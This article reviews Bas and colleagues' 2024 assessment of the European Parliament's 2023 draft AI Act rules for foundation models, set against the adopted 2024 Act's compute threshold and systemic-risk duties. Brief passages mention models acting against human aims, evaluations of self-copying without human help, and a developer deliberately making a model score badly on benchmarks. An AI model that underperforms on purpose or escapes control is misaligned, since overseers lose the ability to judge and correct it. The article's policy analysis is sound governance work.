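# Bas, Salinas, Tinoco and Sevilla's assessment of the EU AI Act's rules for frontier AI

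## The paper and the 2023 draft law it examined

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (AI), and one of the first binding laws on AI anywhere. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. In 2023, while the EU institutions were still negotiating it, Guillem Bas, Claudette Salinas, Roberto Tinoco and Jaime Sevilla examined whether it could deal with the risks of frontier models. These are the most capable general AI models of their time, which may have abilities dangerous to public safety. The four considered both misuse, such as cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons, and future systems that act on their own against human aims. They worked at the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), a Spanish-speaking organisation that studies global catastrophic risks. In *The EU AI Act*, Bas, Salinas and colleagues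 (2024) found the draft's provisions "generally adequate, but insufficiently defined in some areas and lacking in others".

Bas and colleagues assessed the European Parliament's position on the AI Act ("Parliament's draft" for short), which never became law in that form. In EU lawmaking, the Commission makes a proposal, the Parliament and the Council (where the member governments sit) each adopt a position, and the institutions then negotiate a common version. Two parliamentary committees agreed the wording of Parliament's draft on 11 May 2023, as Inside Privacy (2023) reported. The full Parliament adopted it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). Bas and colleagues used the May version, but this matters little because the passages they quote on general models recur almost word for word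 in the June text, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

The paper by Bas and colleagues appeared in the journal *Inteligencia Artificial* on 5 January 2024, but it describes the Parliament and the Council as still negotiating. The negotiators had announced a political agreement nearly four weeks earlier, on 9 December 2023, according to ORCG's *Retrospective of our contribution to the EU AI Act*. The newest item in the paper's bibliography is a news article of 7 November 2023. Anyone who reads the paper as a review of the adopted Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since 1 August 2024, will get the article numbers, the legal categories and the status of the AI Office wrong.

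### The authors and their reasons

ORCG took part in the debate it was analysing. It describes itself in *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) as a "science-diplomacy organization" that formulates proposals for managing global risks in Spanish-speaking countries. *RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023) had already put six recommendations to the Act's negotiators, four of them on frontier models. ORCG lists the January paper among its contributions to the law in its retrospective. It also takes some credit there for the idea of scaling a developer's duties to criteria such as training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

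Sevilla knew training compute well, as first author of *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), a study of its growth. The January paper cites that study for the claim that more computing power has driven recent progress. This background helps explain the paper's yardstick, though it does not discredit the analysis. The yardstick closely resembles ORCG's recommendations elsewhere. Its *AI Risk management in Spain* also treats training compute as an indicator of capability and calls for independent audits and attack-style testing.

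Bas and colleagues give two reasons for caring about the law. The first is the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to spread because companies, wherever they are based, build compliant products to keep European customers. The record on this is mixed. Around the start of 2026, the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano found in *Risk without borders* that India was drawing on the Act for inspiration while China was developing its own framework. It advised the EU to acknowledge the Act's "limited exportability in its current form". The second reason is that the Act, as the first comprehensive framework, would give other legislators an experience to learn from and perhaps a template.

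### How the draft came to cover general models

The Commission's 2021 proposal ranked AI by what people use it for. It banned some uses and attached heavy duties to those it listed as "high-risk", such as checking travel documents at a border or helping a court to interpret the law. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (the company or body that develops it and places it on the EU market) had to put it through a conformity assessment, which checked it against the law's requirements.

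A model that can write code, draft a contract and answer medical questions has no single use to rank by risk. To cover such models, the European Parliament introduced a new legal term, the foundation model, defined as an AI model "trained on broad data at scale", "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many distinct tasks. Parliament reasoned in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, that other companies can reuse one such model in countless products without controlling how its developer made it. A law that bound only those companies would burden those least able to fix a flaw in the model itself.

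Parliament added Article 28b, which placed duties directly on providers of foundation models. Providers had to meet these duties before putting a model on the market, whether they sold it alone, built it into a product, offered it as an online service or released it under an open-source licence. The article did not make foundation models high-risk by default, as Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) stresses, but a system built on one could still be classed as high-risk because of how it was used.

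Article 28b(2) contained seven duties. Bas and colleagues matched each with the provisions for high-risk systems that it resembles:

| Duty | What the provider had to do | Counterpart for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Identify, reduce and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, before and throughout development; document the risks that remain | Article 9 (risk management) |
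| (b) | Use only datasets under suitable governance, with checks on sources and possible biases | Article 10 (data governance) |
| (c) | Achieve "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity, assessed by methods such as model evaluation with independent experts | Articles 9, 13(1), 14, 15 and 43 (risk management, interpretability, human oversight, accuracy and security, conformity assessment) |
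| (d) | Reduce energy use, resource use and waste, and make consumption measurable | None |
| (e) | Write extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions for companies that build on the model | Articles 11 and 13(2) (documentation, instructions) |
| (f) | Set up a quality management system to ensure and document compliance | Article 17 (quality management) |
| (g) | Register the model in an EU database | Article 60 (database) |

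In duty (c), interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model arrives at its output, and corrigibility is the degree to which they can correct it. The difference in drafting is greatest for this duty, which covers in one sentence what the rules for high-risk systems spread across provisions in five articles. Bas and colleagues note that they drew the parallels themselves, since the draft does not, and that Article 28b is briefer and more generic throughout. Some of the duties were also weaker than the table suggests. The energy duty would not apply until technical standards for it existed, and providers could "experiment" in how they met the quality management duty.

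The draft's registration duty came with an annex listing what the database entry had to contain, including the model's capabilities and limitations, test results, and the training resources, "including computing power required". Bas and colleagues treat the last item as part of the technical documentation under (e), and suggest that regulators also make it accessible through the database. But the June text already required it in the database entry, and Parliament wanted the database to be public. The confusion may come from a drafting error, since the annex refers to point (e) although the duty to register is in point (g).

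Article 28b(4) added three further duties for generative AI, the models that produce text, images, audio or video. The paper leaves these aside.

### The AI Office and the power to withdraw a system

The Commission had planned a European Artificial Intelligence Board, which it would chair and which would advise it. Parliament replaced this with an AI Office, an independent EU body based in Brussels with its own legal personality. The Commission would have sat on the Office's management board, but only the national supervisory authorities could have voted.

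Two of the Office's tasks directly concerned frontier models. The first was to oversee foundation models and hold a regular dialogue with their providers about compliance with Article 28b. The second was to issue guidelines on the computing threshold for a "large training run", keep a record of known large training runs, and report every year on the development and spread of foundation models. The draft defined a large training run only as one that needs computing resources "above a very high threshold", and left the Office to set that threshold.

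National authorities had the power to act against companies. Under Article 65, an authority with sufficient reason to think that an AI system posed an unacceptable risk had to evaluate whether the system complied with the law. If it did not, the authority had to order the operator to correct the fault, withdraw the system from the market or recall it within a period suited to the risk. The June text set a general limit of fifteen working days. If the operator failed to act, the authority could restrict or ban the system in its own country, and had to inform the Commission, the AI Office and the other national authorities immediately. The measure counted as justified if neither the Commission nor another national authority objected within three months.

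These powers were considerable, but they depended on a breach of the law. If a system complied with the law but was still seriously dangerous, Article 67 let an authority require the operator to remove the danger, but Parliament deleted the Commission's wording on withdrawal and recall from that article. Vague duties therefore made enforcement harder, because an authority that could not show a breach could not order a model off the market. The AI Office could coordinate joint investigations into cross-border infringements, but national authorities kept the investigative powers.

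### The method

Bas and colleagues collected the policies that researchers had proposed for frontier models and looked for each one in the draft's articles. They sorted the proposals into three groups.

Reporting mechanisms are meant to tell a government which developers are building which models. The argument for them is that training compute correlates strongly with a model's capabilities, so a regulator who knows where the very large training runs take place has early warning of who will soon hold a highly capable model. Developers could report their runs, or regulators could monitor the runs or even the supply of chips. The most resource-intensive models could then face the strictest rules.

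The assessment methods examine the model and its maker. An audit checks an organisation's conduct against a standard, preferably by an outside party. The paper uses a three-layer auditing scheme from Jakob Mökander and colleagues that covers the company's management, the model itself, and the products built on it. Model evaluation tests what a model can do and how it tends to behave. One early example tested whether models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Red teaming is a structured attempt to find flaws by acting as an attacker would. The greater the risk the results show, the tighter the limits on release should be, up to cancelling it.

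Bas, Salinas, Tinoco and Sevilla use "post-deployment control" to mean a provider's ability to monitor, restrict or withdraw a model after release. These measures form a separate group because a model's risk changes after release, as users discover ways to make it more capable or get round its restrictions. The proposals include limiting access to a controlled interface, keeping logs that others can audit, repeating the risk assessment at intervals, and having the legal and technical ability to withdraw a model at short notice.

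Bas and colleagues then compared reporting with duties (e) and (g), assessment with (a) and (c), and post-deployment control with (e) and Article 65, and found post-deployment control the least covered. The comparison does not include data governance, energy use or quality management. Their method is close reading, without a scoring scheme or a stated rule for choosing the literature. They concede that their list of policies is neither exhaustive nor undisputed, but cite a survey of experts to support it.

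### The expert survey behind the yardstick

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, invited 92 experts in the spring of 2023 and received 51 responses. Participants rated up to 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and the label covered OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. Bas and colleagues report 98% support for the assessment policies and for monitoring, 97% for evaluations after deployment, and 78% for registering large training runs. The original bears these figures out:

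| Practice | Agreed, strongly or somewhat | Of these, strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 50 of 51 (98.0%) | 47 |
| Evaluations for dangerous capabilities | 50 of 51 (98.0%) | 44 |
| Third-party model audits | 50 of 51 (98.0%) | 43 |
| External red teaming | 50 of 51 (98.0%) | 42 |
| Monitoring of systems and their uses | 50 of 51 (98.0%) | 40 |
| Evaluations after deployment | 36 of 37 (97.3%) | 29 |
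| Registering large training runs with a state body | 40 of 51 (78.4%) | 19 |

The 97% figure is based on fewer responses than the others because that statement was optional. The drop in support for registration is larger than the 78% suggests, since fewer than half of those who agreed with it agreed strongly. Another statement about advance notice, on telling a government before deploying a powerful model, drew 72.5% agreement, while reporting accidents and near misses to governments and other labs drew 96%. Support was thus lower where a state would learn of a company's plans beforehand, which is the subject of the paper's reporting group. Schuett and colleagues speculate that respondents were unsure which state body would be the right one.

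Schuett and colleagues received 51 responses to their survey. They chose people they considered leading experts in a small field, and acknowledge a likely bias towards experts they already knew. Twenty-five respondents worked at AGI labs and none reported working in government, so the percentages cannot be generalised to all AI researchers, still less to regulators. Schuett and colleagues also suspect that agreement was nearly unanimous partly because the statements were abstract, and that more detailed ones would have attracted less agreement. For example, "Commission external red teams" does not specify how large the team should be, how long it should work, or what should happen if it finds a problem.

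The survey is also not a fully independent check on the literature. Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, two of its authors, also wrote several of the proposals that Bas and colleagues collected. Toby Shevlane, whose work on model evaluation and controlled access Bas and colleagues use heavily, was among the respondents. The survey's statements also concerned what companies should do, so an expert could want every lab to commission an outside audit and still doubt that a law should compel it or that the auditors exist yet.

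## What the authors found adequate and missing in the draft

Bas and colleagues approved of the draft's general direction. It would require providers to manage risks and test their models, as the literature on frontier models had urged, and they called its governance structure "arguably the most ambitious to date". That structure had three levels: notified bodies (independent organisations that check some high-risk systems before sale), national authorities and the AI Office. Only the last two had much to do with frontier models. Article 28b required no conformity assessment, so notified bodies had nothing to certify, although they could attend the AI Office's meetings with providers. The paper's criticisms concern the draft's requirements for providers.

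### A category without a measure of capability

The term "foundation model" arguably covered every recently released frontier model. But its definition did not mention high capability or any objective indicator of it, which Bas and colleagues regarded as a flaw in the law's scope. A model qualified if its developer had trained it broadly and designed it for general use, so Article 28b placed the same seven duties on every provider, whether its model was the world's most capable or a modest one.

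The June text, as the European Parliament (2024) later published it in the EU's Official Journal, confirms this. One recital excludes pre-trained models with a narrower set of applications, on the ground that they are easier to interpret and predict. The text therefore distinguishes general models from narrow ones but has no rule for telling strong general models from weak ones.

Bas and colleagues saw the draft's term "large training run" as a possible basis for a separate category of frontier models. But Parliament had attached the term to the AI Office's tasks, and the duties in Article 28b would have been the same whatever the size of a provider's training run. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, had already suggested a class of "systemic foundation models", identified by measures such as investment and training compute. Spain, which then held the presidency of the Council,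 had proposed a "high-impact" class with thresholds for the Commission to define.

The lack of a threshold also led to the opposite complaint, that the draft required too much. Parliament exempted many free and open-source AI components from the law but expressly excluded foundation models from that exemption. A small team that released a modest open model would therefore have had to document it, register it and run a quality management system, just as OpenAI would. A breach could cost a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, though the rules on penalties had to take small companies' interests into account. Those who found the draft too weak and those who found it too demanding could both want a threshold but disagree about how much to require above it.

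### Reporting without advance notice

For the three groups of policies, Bas and colleagues gave one diagnosis each:

| Policy | Diagnosis by Bas and colleagues | Provisions they examined |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting mechanisms | "Explicit requirements are lacking but the basis for them exists" | Article 28b(2)(e) and (g) |
| Assessment methods | "Requirements are appropriate but insufficient and undefined" | Article 28b(2)(a) and (c) |
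| Post-deployment control | "Important requirements are lacking" | Article 28b(2)(e) and Article 65 |

Bas and colleagues found that the draft's reporting rules lacked a duty to notify the authorities of a large training run. The registration duty came close, since the public database entry had to include the computing power and training time.

These details would have arrived late, however, because a provider had to register a model only before putting it on the market, when training was already over. Article 2(5d) of the European Parliament's text exempted research, testing and development before that point, except for tests in real-world conditions, provided that the developer respected fundamental rights and other EU law. A company could train a very large model, study it for a year and then shelve it without ever registering it. Registration at release could therefore not give governments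 the early warning that reporting was meant to provide. Adding a line to Article 28b would probably not have been enough to fix this, because the exemption for development would still have applied.

The draft went a little further than Bas and colleagues acknowledge. Article 56b(r) gave the AI Office the task to "record and monitor known instances of large training runs", so Parliament had already chosen a body to keep a list of these runs. Bas and colleagues quote the parts of the provision on thresholds and the annual report, but omit this phrase. Their criticism still holds, because the Office could record only the runs it knew about and developers did not have to report them. However, advance registration of training runs had the least support of the policies for which they cite survey results.

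### Assessment by methods of the provider's choice

Under Article 28b(2)(c), a provider had to reach "appropriate levels" of safety and other qualities and assess them by appropriate methods, "such as model evaluation with the involvement of independent experts". Because outside evaluation was only an example, a provider could argue that using its own staff and tests was appropriate too. Duty (a), on identifying and reducing risks, also mentioned independent experts only as an example. High-risk systems, by contrast, had to pass a conformity assessment before sale. Bas and colleagues warned that the lack of detail could turn the duties for foundation models into "mere recommendations".

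They base their worry on an argument about competition, citing work by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield. Thorough testing costs the developer money and delays release, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. If a rival can satisfy the law with a quick internal test, the careful company loses time and customers and has a reason to test less itself. A compulsory minimum weakens that incentive because every competitor has to meet it. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper presents it as a possibility and gives no example of a company that cut its testing for this reason.

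Parliament's justification, in Recital 60h, was that expertise in conformity assessment for foundation models "is lacking" and that methods for outside audits were "still under development". Meanwhile, the industry was developing methods such as model evaluation and red teaming that partly served the purpose of an audit. The lack of expertise is a serious concern, since legally requiring a certificate achieves little if nobody knows how to test the models. Bas and colleagues accept part of this reasoning, saying that industry practitioners might be best placed to govern AI while no dedicated institution exists. As an alternative to leaving the details to developers, they suggest that the law set general duties and that technical standards later spell them out, as with high-risk systems.

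But the European Parliament meant some of this vagueness to be temporary. Under Article 40, a foundation model that met harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, would count as complying with the parts of Article 28b that those standards covered. The Commission had to request standards for all the law's requirements within two months of its entry into force. If the organisations refused the work, delayed it unduly or delivered something inadequate, Article 41 let the Commission adopt its own specifications. How much testing the law would eventually require depended on standards that did not yet exist, and a provider could still show compliance in another way.

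The comparison with high-risk systems also makes the rules for those systems look stricter than they were. Under Recital 64, providers would generally carry out the conformity assessment themselves, except for AI in regulated products and certain biometric systems. Copying that procedure into Article 28b would have required foundation model providers to follow a fixed set of steps, but not necessarily to use an outside examiner.

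"Mere recommendations" is also too strong because Article 28b required providers to achieve a result, even where it left the method open, and a provider that fell short faced a fine. But a breach would have been hard to prove. Without an agreed test, an authority would have had to show that a model's level of safety was not "appropriate" in a dispute with a company that knew the model far better.

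### Control after release

Bas and colleagues criticised the draft's provisions on post-deployment control most harshly. They found that it required almost nothing of providers beyond writing instructions for the companies that built on their models. Organisations that used high-risk systems, by comparison, had to arrange human oversight and keep logs for later audits.

Bas et al. argue that instructions are a weak safeguard for a general model because a fast, large-scale release reaches many people, some of whom will look for harmful uses, and because skilled attackers can alter the model itself. Yet the draft required no access policy or rate limits, which cap how much a user can ask of a model in a given time. National authorities could order a withdrawal under Article 65, but a provider without monitoring or safeguards might be unable to limit the damage or reverse the release.

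In writing "virtually no", Bas and colleagues overlook several provisions in the European Parliament's text. Most importantly, duty (c) required providers to design and develop their models to achieve appropriate levels of safety and cybersecurity "throughout its lifecycle". Bas and colleagues replace those three words with an ellipsis when they quote the duty. A model that was safe at release but that users could easily subvert a month later would be hard to reconcile with the omitted words. The quality management system under duty (f) had to "ensure and document compliance with this Article", which includes the lifecycle requirement. Providers also had to keep their database entries up to date, including the description of foreseeable risks and the measures against them.

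None of this amounts to a plan for controlling a released model. The lifecycle duty governed how a provider should "design and develop" the model, and the testing it mentioned took place "during conceptualisation, design, and development". A provider could argue that it had fulfilled the duty by building the model well. The quality management duty didn't specify what the quality management system had to include, whereas the equivalent article for high-risk systems did. Under Recital 60f, companies that offered a model as an online service were meant to cooperate with their business customers for as long as the service lasted. But a recital only helps to interpret the articles, and this one exempted a provider that handed over the model with enough information.

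The rules for high-risk systems support the paper's view better. Article 61 required their providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Article 62 required them to report serious incidents that breached fundamental-rights law within 72 hours of learning of them. Parliament could have extended these duties to foundation models as such, but did not. The paper is therefore right that the draft lacked duties to monitor these models' use, report incidents and keep a means of withdrawal ready, although the draft did address the period after release.

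Bas and colleagues are less convincing on Article 28(2). They read it as releasing the original provider from responsibility once someone else substantially modified its system, and concluded that it might discourage providers from preventing alterations. The release in the June text was narrower, applying when another company put its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modified one, or modified another system so that it became high-risk. It also applied to providers of foundation models when someone integrated their model directly into a high-risk system. Even then, the original provider lost its provider status only for "that specific AI system" and had to give the new provider documentation, technical access and other help.

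An attacker who strips a model's safeguards to write malicious software would not normally make the system high-risk, because that label covered only listed uses and certain regulated products. The original provider would keep its duties under Article 28b. The possible disincentive therefore applied mostly to ordinary commercial adaptation, not to the misuse that most concerned Bas and colleagues.

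### Keeping the law up to date

Since Parliament had already had to rework the Commission's proposal to cover foundation models, Bas and colleagues infer that the final Act would probably become outdated as well. They therefore examined how easily the institutions could revise it. The draft offered several means, but they did not all reach foundation models:

| Means of revision | What it could change | Effect on foundation models |
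|---|---|---|
| AI Office guidelines, Article 56b(r) | The threshold for a large training run | Direct, but no provider duty depended on the threshold |
| Commission guidelines, Article 82b | The practical application of the law | Direct, since they would cover Article 28b |
| Delegated acts, Article 73 | Annexes on high-risk uses, technical documentation, declarations of conformity and conformity assessment | No power to amend Article 28b |
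| Yearly assessment, Article 84 | Lists of high-risk uses, banned practices and systems with transparency duties | Mostly indirect |
| Review every two years, Article 84 | Potentially the whole law, through a new proposal | Direct, but only through new legislation |
| Reports on regulatory sandboxes, Article 53 | Suggestions for revision, drawn from supervised trials of new systems | Indirect |

A delegated act lets the Commission amend specified parts of a law without a full new legislative procedure. It was the quickest binding instrument on the list, but it applied mainly to the rules for high-risk systems. Guidelines and technical standards could change how people read Article 28b, but Parliament and Council would have had to agree to any change in the duties themselves. Bas and colleagues list most of these instruments without making these distinctions. They also don't mention that the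 European Parliament's June text required the review every two years to cover "the legal regime governing foundation models", which counts in the draft's favour.

Bas and colleagues recommend "experimentalist governance", in which institutions treat every solution as incomplete and continually readjust both ends and means. They close by citing the legal scholar Pablo Ibáñez Colomo, who studied how EU telecommunications law had held up over time, in support of a law that keeps changing. But in the passage they quote, he says future-proof regulation succeeds less through its initial drafting than through regulators and lawmakers who can "credibly commit, over time, to the same design". He adds that a lasting regime needs mechanisms that deter stakeholders from departing from its approach.

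Taken at face value, the two positions conflict, because Ibáñez Colomo thinks laws last by staying constant and Bas and colleagues think they last by adapting. His words do support their point that the conduct of institutions matters more than clever drafting. They could support more if "design" means the basic structure of a law and not its details. Legislators could give companies a firm commitment that stricter duties follow greater capability, and still let a regulator move the computing threshold every year to keep pace with the technology.

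This repair has a limit, because a regime that changes its goals is not committed to the same design in any useful sense. Rules that make it hard to depart from a design also obstruct both lobbyists who want to weaken a law and reformers who want to strengthen it. The paper does not specify which parts of the Act should be hard to change and which should be easy, and it leaves the question of how adaptability would work in practice to further research. The quotation works as a warning that good revision clauses are not enough, but it counts against constant adjustment.

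### What providers were already doing

Whether the draft's requirements were too demanding depended partly on how far companies were from meeting them. Bommasani, Klyman and two colleagues at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models measured this the day after Parliament's vote, in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (2023). They extracted 22 requirements from the draft and selected the 12 they could assess from public information. Three of these concerned data, two computing resources, four the model itself and three its deployment. They graded each of ten providers on its flagship model, giving 0 to 4 points per requirement, for a maximum of 48.

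The two lead authors scored every provider separately before the whole group settled the final marks. Their agreement was substantial, at 0.74 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by chance and reaches 1 when two graders always agree. Only Hugging Face/BigScience achieved at least 75% of the points, while AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic fell below 25%. Tech Brew (2023) gave the totals for four of the models, and Techzine's *Research* reported that three others had fewer than ten points:

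| Model | Provider | Points out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Hugging Face/BigScience | 36 |
| PaLM 2 | Google | 27 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 25 |
| LLaMA | Meta | 21 |
| Claude, Jurassic-2, Luminous | Anthropic, AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha | Under 10 each |

These grades mainly measure disclosure. A company that tested carefully but published little could still score badly. Kevin Klyman, one of the four researchers, pointed out in Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023) that providers often did not reveal how well their safeguards worked, so "we cannot tell just how risky some foundation models are".

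Providers also scored poorly on copyrighted training data, energy use and evaluation. The draft's database entry would have required them to explain why their remaining risks could not be reduced, and none had done so. OpenAI left GPT-4's training compute, among much else, out of its report on the model, citing competition and safety. The draft would therefore have forced a real change in what providers report, even without requiring advance notice of training runs.

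Open release involved a trade-off. EleutherAI released its model openly and earned 19 of the 20 points for data and computing resources, while Google kept control of PaLM 2 and earned 11 of 12 for deployment. Bommasani and colleagues note that open release makes a model much harder to monitor or control. The gap Bas and colleagues found in post-deployment duties would therefore have mattered most for the providers that disclosed the most about how they built their models.

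The Stanford group also supports the finding that the draft left its duties undefined. It had to write its own marking scheme because Parliament had not specified how to interpret the requirements, and it found that standards for evaluating models were still unfinished, as Parliament had conceded in Recital 60h. Like the critics of the draft's scope, the group wanted some gradation, and it suggested that a further duty to disclose how people use a model might apply only to the most influential providers. In the following months, the group "extensively engaged with EU legislators", according to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024).

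Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compliance was feasible. They thought many providers could reach totals in the high 30s or 40s through plausible changes. Taking the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face/BigScience's marks on each requirement gives 42 points, almost 90% of the maximum, so between them the two had already done most of what the 12 requirements cover. This is weaker evidence that any single company could do it all, because the total combines the strengths of a closed release with those of an open one. The scores also understate the difficulty of complying with all 22 requirements, because the 12 exclude several of the most substantive ones, which outsiders could not judge.

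## What the adopted Act of 2024 changed

The January paper mostly diagnosed problems, and Guillem Bas proposed remedies in two shorter documents written for the final negotiations. His position paper of October 2023 gave the negotiators draft wording for six changes. It defined a "frontier model" by a threshold of training compute and required the provider to have independent experts evaluate the model, manage its risks throughout its life, and control access when offering it as an online service, with monitored logs and contingency plans for misuse. Bas also asked for an AI Office with its own legal personality, and for a rule that an open-source licence should not exempt any frontier model from these requirements.

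The threshold made the other demands easier to defend. Bas argued that a law targeting a handful of well-funded companies could require more of them while easing the burden on small developers. Weaker open models could be exempt.

In *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, a note from late 2023, Bas recommended starting with training compute to define the top tier because regulators could measure and check it. Auditors could compare the compute a developer claimed to have used with its budget and logs of chip use, and only a few companies own enough hardware for the largest runs. Bas advised against relying on benchmarks (standard tests of performance) for the time being, because models soon reach top scores on them and a developer could train a model to do badly on purpose.

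### The two-tier compromise

France, Germany and Italy soon opposed Spain's proposal for a separate upper tier. In November 2023, they rejected binding rules for foundation models, which they feared would hold back European companies, and wanted developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The compromise of 9 December kept both tiers and made both binding. It also let providers use codes to show that they comply. According to European Sources Online, Parliament endorsed the agreed text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May.

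The adopted Act dropped the term "foundation model". It sets basic duties for all "general-purpose AI models", mainly on documentation and copyright, and further duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Open-source developers are exempt from much of the documentation unless their model is classed as having systemic risk, as Bas had wanted.

### How the compute threshold works

A general-purpose model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Commission says the criteria include the model's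 test results, number of users and access to tools.

A developer can calculate training compute from its hardware. Bas described the method in 2023, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) express it as a formula:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U the share of that peak that the chips achieve on average. Bas put this share at usually 30% to 40%. Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, and achieves 35% of the peak. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so:

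10,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP

This run would cross the Act's threshold on its thirty-fourth day. The company could check the result by a second method in the guidelines. For many large language models, this method multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of training tokens (short pieces of text), then multiplies the product by six. For a model with 300 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this also gives 2.7 × 10^25. If the two results differed greatly, an auditor would have reason to ask questions.

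Bas had suggested a lower threshold, 10^24 FLOP, which the run in the example would pass on its fourth day. The note lists nine models above that level, from Baidu's Ernie 3.0 Titan at 1.04 × 10^24 to OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25, using estimates from Epoch, a research group that Sevilla co-founded. The adopted threshold of 10^25 was ten times as high as Bas's and, on these figures, would initially have covered only GPT-4. The next largest model, Google's PaLM 2, reached 7.34 × 10^24. Bas did not want to go below 10^24, because a threshold of 10^23 would have added about twenty models, including the open model BLOOM, whose makers probably could not have afforded the stricter duties.

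### A number in the law

Bas advised against writing any number into the law. The note's proposed definition referred to a "resource-intensive training process" and left the thresholds and benchmarks to the Commission, because the right number would change. It would fall as better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, but rise as regulators learned to manage the risks of older models.

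The negotiators instead put 10^25 in Article 51 and told the Commission to amend it by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. This let companies plan around 10^25 as soon as the Act was law, whereas under Bas's wording the upper tier would have had no boundary until the Commission set one. The drawback is that an outdated number stays in force until the Commission replaces it. The threshold was still 10^25 in the version of the Act current on 27 July 2026.

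ORCG claims only modest credit for the compute criterion, writing that it was pleased "to have contributed with information". The claim is plausible, because Bas had sent the negotiators a paper recommending such a criterion weeks before they agreed on one. But the timing does not show that the paper changed anyone's mind, and ORCG cites no negotiator who says it did. According to Bas's own note, other people had proposed tiers earlier, and the United States had just adopted a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The negotiators also departed from Bas's advice on the size of the EU threshold, on whether to write it into the law, and on the independence of the AI Office, which became part of the Commission. ORCG was probably one of several groups urging similar rules.

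### Notice before training

The draft had no duty to report a large training run in advance. Under Article 52 of the adopted Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will (European Commission, *Article 52*). Companies reserve chips for a large run well ahead, so they usually know before training starts. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the compute before the main run and notify it then if the estimate is above 10^25. The notice should give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the company calculated it.

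This is close to what the January paper recommended, though the notice contains little about risk. The guidelines also give companies some leeway by accepting estimates accurate to within 30%. A company could report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

A larger limitation is that the duty applies only to providers, who by definition place a model on the EU market. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission interprets this to include some models that a company uses only internally, if they are essential to a service it sells or affect people's rights in the EU. But the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. A company can therefore train a very large model purely for research, with no plan to offer it in Europe, without telling the Commission.

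A provider above the threshold may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider must prove this, and its duties continue while the European Commission considers the case. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to leave the upper tier, since a model that needs them still carries the risk they address. A better argument is that the model is no longer among the most advanced. The threshold is fixed, but high-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models, so an older model can in principle leave the category.

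### The duties in Article 55

Providers in the upper tier have four further duties, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces in full. They must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including documented adversarial testing (the Act's term for what the paper calls red teaming);
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, release or use;
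- track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Measured against the gaps in Parliament's draft, the result is uneven:

| Gap in the draft | Adopted Act | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No measure of high capability | Article 51: compute threshold and designation by the Commission | Closed |
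| No advance notice of large training runs | Article 52: notice within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold | Closed for models meant for the EU market |
| Testing duty without detail | Article 55(1)(a): state-of-the-art protocols, documented adversarial testing | Partly closed |
| Independent evaluation optional | Article 55(1)(a): no mention of outside evaluators | Open |
| No duty to report incidents | Article 55(1)(c): reports to the AI Office | Closed |
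| No duty to monitor use, limit access or prepare for withdrawal | Article 55(1)(b): mitigation of risks from use, without specific measures | Partly closed |
| No quick way to revise the rules for general models | Article 51(3): the Commission can change the threshold, but not the duties in Article 55 | Partly closed |

Control after release improved more than the table may suggest. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to start with the main training run and continue through its use, and expects providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout. A provider would struggle to do that without learning how people use its model. But Article 55 does not require the logs, access controls or contingency plans in Bas's draft wording. It leaves these details to codes of practice and technical standards, much as Parliament's draft had left them to standards.

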